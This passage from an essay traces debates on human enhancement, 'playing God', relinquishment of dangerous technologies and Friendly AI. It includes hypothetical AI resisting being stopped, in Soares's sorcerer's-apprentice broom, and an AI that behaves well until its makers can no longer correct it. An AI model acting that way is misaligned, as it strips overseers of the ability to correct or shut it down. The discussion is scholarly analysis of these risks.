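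Software is also easy to copy, whereas cloning an enhanced adult produces a baby. This matters for Bostrom's example about height. Tall people do not gang up on short people partly because they disagree with one another about nearly everything else. Ten thousand copies of a machine, all working toward the same state of the world, would have much less to disagree about. Software copies of a person might cooperate less well, since each could want the original's house and spouse, but they would still share more memories and loyalties than the members of any ordinary political movement.

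The best reason for treating machines as a special case is that they might not share human values. An enhanced person would normally grow up among people and have the usual capacities for sympathy and shame, whereas a machine would have whatever goals its makers managed to give it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He imagined a machine that has the goal of making people smile and achieves it by paralysing their faces into permanent smiles. It is hard to imagine a person making that mistake, however intelligent she became. Some people in AI safety would rather enhance human beings than build a superintelligence.

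But human values don't protect against the danger that Annas and colleagues described, since people with ordinary human values have carried out every genocide in history. An enhanced person might also lose those values. Bostrom's posthumans could control their own emotions, and an upload could edit its mind directly. Someone who removed her capacity for guilt because it was unpleasant would become more dangerous without meaning to.

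The size of the ability gap matters most, because it determines whether other people could stop a being that turned against them. A genetically enhanced person would still have one body, need sleep and live somewhere others could find. The far more capable posthumans that transhumanists hoped for could be harder to stop. If one of them arrived long before the rest, it would clearly fall under Bostrom's exception. If everyone advanced together, nobody could take over, so his demand for wide access was a safety measure as well as a matter of fairness. Wide access would do less to protect people who used the freedom he promised them to decline enhancement.

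So Bostrom was justified in treating superintelligent machines differently from people with better memories or longer lives. The same reasoning doesn't show that uploads or radically enhanced people would be safe in general. They would have the advantage of starting with human values, but an upload would share a machine's speed and capacity for copying, and both uploads and radically enhanced people might be impossible to restrain.

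### The danger from a few malicious people

Bostrom's replies to the lawyers concern conflict between groups. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that a single person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which was already bringing weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups and individuals. Among billions of people, a few are bound to want to use them. Persson and Savulescu argued that faster progress makes things worse in this respect until people find effective means of moral enhancement, such as drugs or genetic changes that make people more altruistic and just. They thought such treatments should be compulsory if they were ever safe and effective, but did not expect them soon.

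Persson and Savulescu's argument relies on the claim that it is easier to do great harm than equally great good. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they pointed out that most drivers could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, while few ever have the chance to save as many. They compared a life to a house of cards, which falls when someone removes a single card. They also held that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools and is badly suited to technology that can affect the whole planet. They listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that might soon give many people the power to destroy life on Earth.

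The British philosopher John Harris had rejected the claim about harm in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), citing the passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight with 290 people aboard, and the vaccination programme that eradicated smallpox. He added that incompetent people may be as dangerous as wicked ones, and that better morals would not cure incompetence. His main argument was that if cognitive enhancement were delayed, people would go on dying of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured, and would have weaker defences against epidemics and asteroids. He thought cognitive enhancement was humanity's best means of self-defence, and education the only kind of moral enhancement with a proven record.

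Persson and Savulescu made the stronger argument about harm. The passenger could save the plane only because somebody was trying to destroy it, and such chances are rare. A worldwide programme took ten years to eradicate smallpox, whereas a few people could start an epidemic much faster by releasing the virus in major airports. Harris was right about the harm of delay, but Persson and Savulescu denied ever asking for cognitive enhancement to wait. They wanted some of the extra scientific ability to go into moral enhancement. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese later used this point to object that the proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement too.

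After these concessions, the argument gives a reason to speed up moral enhancement but only a weak reason to slow down cognitive enhancement. It applies even to modest enhancements, which Bostrom's exception does not cover. Even if the enhanced people were entirely peaceful, somebody else could get hold of their inventions and use them to do harm.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar had once defended parents who wanted to enhance their children. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he still accepted moderate enhancement but opposed radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond what unaltered humans can do. According to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), Agar argued that human art, relationships and morality are valuable from a human point of view, and that nobody has evidence that posthumans would care about them. Bostrom expected posthumans to go on enjoying quantum physics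 and chess, but Bronstein sided with Agar, remarking that few people enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair as chimpanzees do.

Agar thought that humans and posthumans might be too unequal to owe each other anything, so posthumans could come to use humans as mere means. In his most specific example, people who expected to live for many centuries would have more to lose from illness, and so more reason to test their treatments on people with ordinary lifespans.

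Agar later argued that such conduct might be morally right. Allen Buchanan had held that no moral status is higher than a person's. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) replied that "post-persons" with a higher status are possible, and that people should avoid anything that risks creating them. According to *Weak transhumanism*, he thinks post-persons might be justified in treating ordinary persons as people now treat animals, for instance in medical testing. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) was sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but denied that creating them would be wrong.

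Agar's claim about higher status is doubtful, since very clever people do not have more rights than others now. But even a false belief in superior status would be enough to endanger ordinary humans, just as it would be enough to fulfil Fukuyama's prediction about equality.

In 2010 Agar argued that defenders of radical enhancement had to prove they could avoid the dark outcomes he described. He thought it lazy of them to accuse people who raised such problems of status quo bias. Bostrom had asked for nearly the same proof from anyone launching a superintelligence. Yet Agar's *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) opposed Bostrom's call to delay human-level AI until researchers knew how to control what came after it.

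Agar compared controlling AI to building a car battery with a longer range, a problem engineers can expect to solve by continuing their current work. He thought machines would learn to act in the world gradually. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but could not plan a visit there. Early agents would be clumsy, so programmers would notice and correct their bad aims, much as parents do with children. He also expected many AIs of varying ability to keep one another in check. Bostrom had made much the same argument about enhanced people, relying on institutions and a continuum of abilities.

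Watson is a dated example, because AI systems now plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. Gradual progress would still give programmers many chances to correct the mistakes they could see. But a machine that understood what its makers wanted might behave well until they could no longer correct it. Bostrom had described this danger in *Superintelligence*, and it has no counterpart in battery design. Agar accepted that some risk of extinction would remain, but thought that benefits such as better cancer treatment justified it, as the benefits of exercise justify a small risk of a heart attack while jogging. He had not accepted this reasoning from advocates of radical enhancement, who also promised to cure disease.

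## What "playing God" objects to, and how AI safety thinkers answer it

Annas and colleagues wanted the law to stop anyone from engineering a new human species, and Bostrom wanted anyone who launched a superintelligence to show first that it was safe. Popular writers often put worries of this kind more briefly, by accusing scientists of playing God. The accusation is hard to assess because it can mean several things. *The view of synthetic biology in the field of ethics*, a 2024 review, records the complaint that people who make it can leave their moral principle unstated, which stifles debate. At least four principles might lie behind it:

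- Some roles, such as creating life, belong to God, and people should not usurp them.
- People should not act where they know too little to foresee or control the results.
- Nobody should hold power over others without having to answer to them.
- People should respect what is given to them, instead of treating all of nature as material for their plans.

An atheist can hold any of these principles except the literal objection to usurping God's role, which requires belief in God. Sandel's argument about giftedness appeals to respect for what is given. The worry about power is familiar from medicine. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Playing God*, society puts anyone with power over life and death in a godlike role, and then fears that the person will give in to pride.

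### What theologians told a presidential commission

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed an inventor to patent an oil-eating bacterium. Days later the heads of Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Jimmy Carter about the danger from "those who would play God" through genetic engineering. A presidential commission on medical ethics, a predecessor of the council that Kass later chaired, studied the question and published its findings in *Splicing Life* (1982).

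The commission asked the three organisations what was wrong with gene splicing from a religious point of view. The scholars they appointed described humans as co-creators with God, who have a duty to use their abilities for human benefit and can do great harm by misusing them. The scholars did not accuse anyone of usurping God's role.

The commission then looked for another sense in which scientists might be interfering with nature. Spectacles and heart surgery also interfere with it. If interfering means breaking nature's laws, gene splicing doesn't do that, and some believers would think it arrogant to suppose that anyone but God could. The commission saw nothing wrong with crossing species lines as such, since farmers already breed mules and tangelos. It was more troubled by partly human hybrids. Their intelligence might make people want to use them as slaves, but would also make enslaving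 them harder to justify.

The commission kept one part of the objection to "playing God", a warning about ignorance that it called the phrase's "rational kernel". It recalled Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague and the sorcerer's apprentice, stories in which someone makes a servant to gain more control over the world and ends up with less. On this reading, gene splicing was not wrong in itself, but anyone who practised it should remember how little people can foresee.

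In a footnote, the commission quoted Kass's 1971 remark that biomedical technology makes possible many things people should never do. But Kass objected to more than miscalculation, and the commission's reading omits his other objections. It also omits concerns about power, although the commission noted in another footnote that some critics feared corporations would control genetic engineering, and that governments had been involved in the worst abuses of genetics.

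The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady gave a broader account in *Human Enhancement* (2009), a collection that Bostrom edited with Savulescu. According to Streiffer's 2010 review of the book, Coady thought that religious and secular critics shared a worry about "unjustified confidence in knowledge, power, and virtue". Including virtue improves the account because someone who could predict every consequence of a technology might still use it selfishly, and the commission's warning about ignorance would not apply to them.

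*Playing God*, a chapter in a later collection on enhancement, adds a reason why ignorance might grow as technology advances. New technology gives people control over things that nobody used to decide, such as the climate, so they have no experience of deciding them well. Kass had made a similar point about redesigning the species.

Religious opinion has remained divided. Campbell and Walker's *Religion and Transhumanism* (2005) reported that believers commonly saw re-engineering humanity as playing God. Mark Walker, a philosopher and transhumanist, argued that they need not. He wrote that if people are God's children, they might be meant to grow up and become like their father, and technology could help them do it, though he admitted that this was a somewhat radical idea. According to The ISCAST Journal's review of *Playing God*, a 2024 book on science and religion by Nick Spencer and Hannah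 Waite, the two think the warning "has no place in these debates".

### How ordinary people use the phrase

*Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019) reports seven studies of what Americans think about playing God. A pilot study suggested that people distinguish playing God from tampering with nature. They thought that airline executives who conspired to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature, and they thought the reverse about drivers whose cars emitted carbon monoxide.

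In the first main study, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God. Another 82 rated how morally acceptable the same procedures were. The correlation was −0.50, so the more the first group thought a procedure involved playing God, the less acceptable the second group tended to find it. In the second study, 365 people gave both ratings for four practices. The correlation was −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccination, −0.25 for autonomous military drones and −0.17 for technologies that warm the climate.

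Waytz and Young also wrote a seven-item questionnaire to measure how strongly a person objects to playing God. People with high scores wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation and more to the Department of Defense. In another study, 306 people divided 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency. High scorers gave less to the charity that used genetically modified rice, even though the instructions called the rice the better solution. This effect was small and lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for politics and religion.

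An experiment by Waytz and Young bears directly on the commission's view that the warning is really about ignorance and its dangers. If the warning were only about that, people should object less to a safer procedure. Waytz and Young described to 494 people an established procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. On seven-point scales, people rated the new procedure as involving more playing God (3.36 against 3.09) and as less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26).

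The differences are small, and a cautious person might reasonably doubt that something new is as safe as described. But a general dislike of novelty does not explain the differences, because participants found a new way of sentencing drug offenders more acceptable than the old one.

In the last study, some people wrote about a time when they or someone they knew had played God, while others wrote about cooking a meal. The first group then rated the 19 procedures as slightly more acceptable, averaging about 4.05 against 3.82. One person had decided as a child which garden insects to kill, and another said that running a small business sometimes felt like playing God. Fewer than a quarter of the examples involved science, so many of these people seem to have been thinking about power. The ratings don't show which principle mattered most to them, because the researchers' definitions combined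 several.

Later studies have asked about AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) surveyed 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans, and found that more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. The American survey tested aversion to playing God as one of three possible explanations, and the results suggest that moral attitudes to interfering with nature may partly explain the link. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most people did not oppose using AI, but most opponents said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial.

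Some objections to AI do come close to the literal charge of usurping God's role. Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" but removed the character's clerical title within two days because of a public backlash (Zheng et al., 2026, *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*).

### The transhumanists' answers

Transhumanists were already preparing answers to critics in July 1998, when Bostrom (1998) sent a mailing list a set of hostile questions and asked for ideas for replies. One question was whether transhumanism was tampering with nature. The message included two answers, apparently from a subscriber named Henri Kluytmans, that people tamper with nature all the time and that doing so distinguishes them from animals. The question of whether the technologies might be dangerous still had no answer.

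Kluytmans's first answer is the commission's point about spectacles. It rebuts the claim that all interference with nature is wrong, but it does not address the fear that people know too little to interfere safely.

Five years later, in *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom offered the "affirmation of human potential" as an alternative to "customary injunctions against playing God", messing with nature and showing hubris. He paired this with a warning, in the next paragraph, that future technology might extinguish intelligent life or gradually wear away things that people value but neglect, such as meaningful relationships. He had rejected the injunction against playing God but kept much of the commission's reason for taking it seriously. But his list of rejected injunctions treats different objections as if they were the same. Hubris includes overconfidence, which he was warning against himself.

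Bostrom and Sandberg turned the warning about ignorance into a practical rule in their chapter of *Human Enhancement*. As Streiffer summarises it, they thought it foolish to assume, without strong evidence, that people could improve on evolution, since doctors often fail even to repair what it has built. They allowed exceptions for much the same reasons that Bostrom and Ord had given for doubting that evolution had optimised human intelligence.

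A critic who worries about human ignorance could accept this rule and argue only about how strictly to apply it, but Sandel could not accept it at all, because it treats human nature as a design that people may revise once they understand it well enough.

### Mistaken goals and the programmers' power

AI safety writers have taken the warning about ignorance further than the commission did, and have used one of the same stories. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, then the executive director of Yudkowsky's institute, analysed Disney's film of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Flooding the workshop does not lower its score. The broom also has a reason to continue after the cauldron looks full, since it can never be completely certain and another bucket makes success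 slightly more likely. For the same reason, it would resist anyone who tried to stop it.

Mickey's mistake was to leave out nearly everything else he cared about. In the story, the sorcerer comes home and stops the flood. Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 essay *Beyond the Reach of God* that humanity has no one to rescue it from its mistakes. He asked readers to imagine a universe that runs on simple mathematical rules, like an unwatched computer simulation. Whatever follows from the rules happens, however terrible for the creatures inside. He thought the real universe was like this, so nothing ensures that people can solve the problems they face, and a large enough mistake kills everyone.

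Yudkowsky admitted that for a time after giving up religion, he still believed that human extinction was somehow not allowed. This helps explain why losing his belief in God did not make him less worried about playing God, in the sense of acting beyond one's knowledge. A believer who builds something dangerous might hope that providence will limit the damage, but Yudkowsky thought people would have to prevent it themselves.

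He took the worry about power just as seriously. If a handful of programmers built a superintelligence and gave it their own values, they would impose those values on everyone, perhaps for ever. Programmers in ancient Athens might have made slavery permanent. His proposed solution, in a 2004 paper, was Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The AI would:

1. Predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.
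2. Find where these improved wishes agree.
3. Act on the agreement and leave alone matters on which people would still disagree, taking more care to avoid what people would object to than to bring about what they would like.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference between a choice and a wish with the example of Fred, who must pick one of two boxes and wants the diamond in one of them. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A respects his choice but denies him what he wished for. The AI would treat humanity's present opinions rather like Fred's request, starting from what people want and correcting for what they do not know.

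The proposal keeps programmers from writing their own moral opinions into the machine, but it does not make them accountable. They would still decide whose wishes to count, how to improve those wishes and when to switch the machine on, all without a vote. The improved wishes might also conflict. A devout Muslim and an atheist may each expect the other to change sides after learning more. Yudkowsky soon considered parts of the paper obsolete and later advised against trying anything so ambitious with a first advanced AI.

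### The clash over Friendly AI

In the summer of 2011 The New Atlantis published two essays against Friendly AI. Charles Rubin, who had earlier criticised Bostrom's imagined Plastic World, wrote the first, *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011). It compares Yudkowsky's ideas with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (first performed in 1921), which introduced the word "robot". In the play, the robots' makers, most of whom mean well, build them to free people from work, and the robots exterminate humanity.

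Rubin directed his argument at *Creating Friendly AI*, an online book Yudkowsky published in 2001. The AI it described would learn morality partly by asking its programmers about hypothetical cases. Rubin saw no reason to think that programmers were better moral teachers than anyone else, so he argued that the machine would inherit the moral confusion and disagreement of its time.

If the machine did become wiser than people, some of its decisions would seem wrong to them, just as a parent's decisions often look cruel to a child. People could not tell whether the machine had made a mistake or understood something they did not, so they would have to trust that it was good. Rubin found this ironic, since the materialists who wanted to build the machine had refused to trust in God's goodness because the world looks so imperfect.

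He also thought the project would be bad for people even if it succeeded. They would take responsibility for building moral machines to escape responsibility for much else. The machine would be a "safe slave", and owning slaves corrupts the owner. As people came to depend on it for harder decisions, they would be its masters in name only.

In *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman responded that nobody could guarantee a machine's good behaviour without first solving all of ethics. Their example was a robot babysitting a boy who asks for ice cream. Yudkowsky's early definition required a friendly AI to do what people ask without causing involuntary harm, which seems to favour giving him the ice cream. But the robot also has to consider his diet, whether he has eaten dinner, how sad he is and how much force to use if he helps himself. Keiper and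 Schulman argued that more computing power would not settle such cases, because people disagree about how much each consideration matters. They also held that a being without longings much like ours could not sympathise with us, and so could not be our friend.

Yudkowsky does not seem to have replied to either essay, but some of his earlier writing answers parts of them. By 2011 he had already replaced the account Rubin attacked with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which the machine would not take its values from the programmers' answers. He had also suggested that someone might inspect the predicted outcome before the machine acted, with the power to veto it. This would protect people from obvious disasters, but Rubin's problem about trust would remain, since whoever held the veto might reject a wise decision or approve a subtly terrible one.

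Yudkowsky had also addressed the danger that people would have nothing left to decide. In a series of essays in 2008 and 2009, he complained that the godlike machines in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels reduce the human characters to minor parts. He thought a superintelligence might do better to improve the background rules of life and let people run their own lives within them. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Friendly AI must make people idle. Rubin could still object that people would know that something far more capable could always rescue them, or had chosen not to.

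Keiper and Schulman set too high a standard when they asked for a guarantee. Babysitters deal with ice cream tolerably well without having solved ethics, and today's chatbots can discuss the case sensibly. But a babysitter's mistakes are small, and the parents can correct them when they come home. A superintelligence only as reliable as a good babysitter would be far more dangerous, and Yudkowsky would have agreed. He and his critics thought that human values were too complicated to write down as a few rules. The critics concluded that the project was hopeless, but Yudkowsky thought somebody had to succeed at it before anyone else built a superintelligence carelessly.

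A reader of The New Atlantis' blog wrote that Thomas Hobbes had described the state as an artificial person, and that nobody has yet solved the problem of keeping a government friendly. When people do manage this problem, they do it by keeping the power to remove their rulers, which they might not have over a superintelligence.

### Carlsmith on respect for what is given

Rubin's complaint that the makers of moral machines wanted to be "masters of nature" resembles Sandel's objection to parents who design their children. For years AI safety writers had little to say about it. Joe Carlsmith, an American philosopher who then worked on AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, took it up in 2024 in a series of essays called *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.)

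Carlsmith called the attitude of *Beyond the Reach of God* "deep atheism". Deep atheists do not trust nature to be kind, and do not assume that intelligence makes a being good. Carlsmith largely shared this distrust, but he worried that it could lead someone to trust nobody else and try to control everything. If a small difference between a machine's values and ours could ruin the future, then small differences between people might be nearly as dangerous once those people had enormous power.

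One of Carlsmith's essays discusses C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which Kass had also drawn on. Lewis feared that one generation would gain the power to decide what all later generations valued. Carlsmith agreed that shaping the values of future minds can be tyrannical, but rejected Lewis's view that only belief in an objective moral order could prevent this tyranny. He wanted the people who shape those values to observe the ordinary liberal virtues of tolerance, fairness and respect for boundaries.

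*On green*, the essay closest to Sandel, takes its title from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, whose five colours each represent an outlook. Blue stands for knowledge, white for morality and order, black for power, and green for harmony with nature and acceptance of how things are. Carlsmith thought that people in his circles understood green badly and tended to translate it into the other colours. Translated into blue, green means that people should leave alone what they do not understand. Translated into white, it means that other creatures may have rights, and into black, that people should accept what they are too weak to change.

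Carlsmith suspected that these translations missed something, which he called attunement in a further essay. Attunement is a receptive kind of attention through which people discover that things matter. Someone who cuts down an ancient redwood to improve the view from a window may understand the ecology perfectly and violate nobody's rights, but still fail to notice what the tree was worth. Sandel would probably say that this person had lost the sense of giftedness.

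Carlsmith did not think that reverence for nature required people to accept disease and death, and he still regarded a misaligned AI as a mortal danger. Developers also cannot simply apply Sandel's advice to parents, because an AI whose makers left its values to chance would be as unbidden as any child but might lack a child's capacity for love and shame.

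## Can a technology be given up, and should it be?

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, which called for the "relinquishment" of technologies too dangerous to develop. Joy wanted people to stop before they built machines that might replace them, whatever values the builders had in mind. According to Muehlhauser (2012), the English writer Samuel Butler had recommended giving up machines as early as 1863. But technologists could not easily dismiss Joy as an outsider, because he had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist.

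### What Joy wanted to relinquish

Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe or microscopic machine could multiply until nobody could stop it. He also thought that knowledge alone might be enough to misuse these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, and he doubted that intelligent machines would turn out as well as enthusiasts imagined.

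Some of his worries resembled those of the bioconservatives. Two years before Fukuyama's book, he warned that genetic engineering could divide people into unequal species and undermine democracy. But unlike Kass and Sandel, he mainly feared extinction.

Joy did not think defences would work. Drexler had proposed an immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but Joy replied that it might attack the living world. He concluded that the only realistic course was to limit dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

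Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had reasoned that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so it would be safer if it did not develop them. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy wanted similar agreements for the new technologies, with inspections of laboratories and computer networks, and an oath committing scientists to report violations. He admitted that inspectors would have more trouble with technologies that companies developed for profit, and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

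He wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies within the three fields but never said exactly which ones, and he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing. His model, the American decision to give up biological weapons, was also less encouraging than he suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. The American decision showed that one country can give up a weapon, and it may have been wise, since the United States had other ways to deter an attack. But it did not show that a treaty can make every country do the same.

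### Kurzweil, More and the *Transhumanist FAQ*

Joy's alarm had begun with a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998 with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with their machines. Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real. But Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it was the result of many industries making things smaller for their own reasons. He argued that a ban would deprive patients of treatments and drive research underground, where terrorists might end up with a monopoly on the knowledge.

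Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, engineers could agree never to build a machine that could copy itself in the natural environment, or could make each machine get its copying instructions from a secure central server. He said that he and Joy agreed that some things should be given up but disagreed about how much.

He was reassured by computer viruses, which he estimated did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. He recognised that these viruses rarely kill anyone, but expected people to respond more vigorously to deadly replicators. The comparison is still poor, because people learned to fight computer viruses by repairing the damage from many infections, and they might not survive the first replicator that could destroy the biosphere.

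Max More's reply, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called relinquishment both unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that could heal or defend them, and that a partial ban would disarm responsible people while leaving the technology to others. He wanted open societies to develop it faster and to work on defences. He also objected that people would die of disease and ageing during any delay.

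More then argued that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress, because "mere survival" is not enough. Bostrom, who put avoiding existential catastrophe first, could not have accepted this.

In the 2003 version of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) summarised the replies to Joy as four arguments:

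- There is no realistic prospect of a worldwide ban.
- The technologies have enormous potential benefits.
- The poorest people may be willing to accept more risk for the sake of a better life.
- A ban may increase the danger, because it delays protective uses and weakens those who obey it relative to those who do not.

The argument about benefits is strong for biotechnology, where a broad ban would lead to many preventable deaths. Those deaths are a reason against a ban, but not necessarily a decisive one. The argument about the poor is reasonable when a sick person chooses an experimental drug, since she takes the risk herself. But a technology that might cause extinction puts everyone at risk, including poor people who would rather not take that risk.

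The argument about defences and rule-breakers is the best of the four, but it is stronger in some cases than in others. A ban on all virus research would stop work on vaccines, but a ban on making one particular virus more deadly might not. Rule-breakers are most dangerous when a small group can succeed alone.

Bostrom qualified his claim that a worldwide ban is unrealistic. He was judging the world of 2003, and he noted that changes in international politics or surveillance could make a ban enforceable.

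Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had debated Joy in 2000, agreed in *Open the Future* (Cascio, 2004) that rivalry between states would defeat any treaty. Rather than ban dangerous technologies or keep them secret, he proposed publishing their details so that millions of people could look for flaws and work on defences. He took the idea from open-source software, where it works well because users can install a repair within hours. A vaccine, however, takes much longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread. Bostrom had taken the opposite view of publication. Researchers in Australia who wanted to control pests had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse, and he was disturbed that they had quickly published their results.

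### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom had already proposed an alternative to bans. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he thought that if a technology was feasible and had large commercial potential, preventing its development was probably impossible. An imperfect ban can still be useful if fewer violations mean less damage, as with a ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But a single violation of a ban on self-replicating machines could kill everyone.

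He argued that people have more influence over how fast technologies develop, and sometimes over the order in which they arrive. Under what he called differential technological development, governments and researchers would try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, they would promote vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons, and would try to have defences against hostile nanomachines ready before many countries could build them.

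Bostrom doubted that anyone could enforce a permanent ban on a profitable technology, but he supported temporary restrictions in some cases. He imagined that a laboratory had built the first general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, and that other people would soon be able to use assemblers to destroy the biosphere. He thought that states should then restrict the technology until defences were ready, and that they should be prepared to attack any country that could not be persuaded to cooperate.

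He applied the same reasoning about order to superintelligence and concluded that it should come early, even though he listed badly programmed superintelligence among the most likely causes of human extinction. He argued that superintelligence could advise governments and speed up work on defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also thought that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

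Bostrom gave no figures for this argument, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction if it arrives first, but 5 per cent if a friendly superintelligence is already there to help. Suppose also that superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction whenever it arrives. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 76 per cent (0.8 × 0.95) if superintelligence comes first and 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) if nanotechnology does.

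The answer can change if researchers use the extra time to make superintelligence safer. If waiting would reduce its risk from 20 to 5 per cent, it makes no difference which technology comes first. If waiting would reduce its risk from 50 to 20 per cent, the chance of survival is 47.5 per cent with superintelligence first and 64 per cent with nanotechnology first. People may therefore have good reason to delay a danger even if they must face it eventually.

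The case for hurrying also depended on nanotechnology being close. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers would probably come within twenty years, but more than 25 years later nobody has built a self-replicating assembler. Bostrom's principle has held up better than his ranking of the technologies, and someone who accepts it today could use it to argue for slowing AI down.

### Yudkowsky's calculation

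Eugen Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, thought building a powerful AI was a terrible idea even if disaster was far from certain. In April 2001 he asked the people who wanted to build one whether they let their children play Russian roulette. He thought Joy was right about the danger but cared little for his remedy: "Relinquishment, shmerlinquishment, just hold the horses until we're ready."

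Yudkowsky replied on 30 April that nobody could eliminate existential risk, so people should choose whichever course carried the least. He compared two options:

1. An attempt to avoid the danger altogether, with a 1 per cent chance of reducing the risk to zero and a 99 per cent chance of leaving a risk of 60 per cent. The total risk is 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 per cent.
2. A course with a certain risk of 20 per cent.

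He thought Joy's "emotional intolerance" of existential risk would lead people to prefer the first option, because they would regard a 20 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of extinction as equally unacceptable. Choosing it would roughly triple the danger. He thought a failed ban would be so dangerous because rogue groups might then develop the technology in secret.

The arithmetic is correct, and it shows a mistake that frightened people could make. But the conclusion depends on figures that Yudkowsky invented. Let *b* be the risk of going ahead, *f* the risk after a failed attempt to stop, and *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds. Trying to stop is safer when (1 − *p*) × *f* is less than *b*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 − *b*/*f*.

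| Risk of going ahead | Risk after a failed attempt to stop | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 100% | 5% |

By Yudkowsky's figures, relinquishment would need a two-in-three chance of success to be worth attempting, and hardly anyone in 2001 would have given it such good odds. But the case for trying is much stronger if going ahead is itself very dangerous. For someone who expects a 95 per cent chance of extinction, a failed ban could add at most five percentage points to the risk. If failure would leave the danger no worse than before, any chance of success justifies trying.

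Yudkowsky's calculation also left out the outcome Leitl wanted, in which people build AI later and more safely. Suppose that a successful delay would reduce the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, and a failed one would raise it to 30 per cent. Delay is then the safer choice if it has a better than 50 per cent chance of success. If failure would raise the risk to 60 per cent, as Yudkowsky assumed, that chance would have to be better than 80 per cent. His calculation did not count permanent renunciation as a loss either, though it could itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

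Yudkowsky had explained in detail why slowing down would increase the risk, and he asked Leitl to explain in equal detail why it would reduce it. He had set out his reasons in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, whose policy section makes the same comparison with worse odds, a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk against the certainty of a 20 per cent risk. He expected computers to keep improving whatever happened to AI research. More computing power would make AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. Over time AI would come within reach of "noncompliant nations", then smaller groups, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". If law-abiding researchers stopped, the leading project would probably belong to people who cared less about safety.

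He accepted that relinquishment might work for some technologies. Opponents of human cloning could succeed by keeping it rare, even if someone occasionally did it in secret. But he called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic", meaning that the first success anywhere could transform the world, so a ban would have to stop everyone. He suggested that anyone who thought this possible should first persuade every country to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

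Yudkowsky was almost as doubtful about regulation. He thought no law could guarantee a friendly AI. He expected Congress to demand something like Asimov's laws, because they sound reassuring and officials could check for them. He instead recommended "selective support", which meant speeding up the technology people want to arrive first, in his case Friendly AI.

The most doubtful part of the argument is his estimate of how hard safety would be. He predicted that even a rushed project would need at most a tenth as many programmer-hours to make its AI friendly as to build the rest of it. If that were true, careful developers would lose little time to careless ones, and there would be little reason to wait. But if making AI safe requires many years of research, delay gives researchers time to do it. A quarter of a century later, they still have no reliable method for giving an AI the values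 they intend.

### Leitl's reasons for waiting

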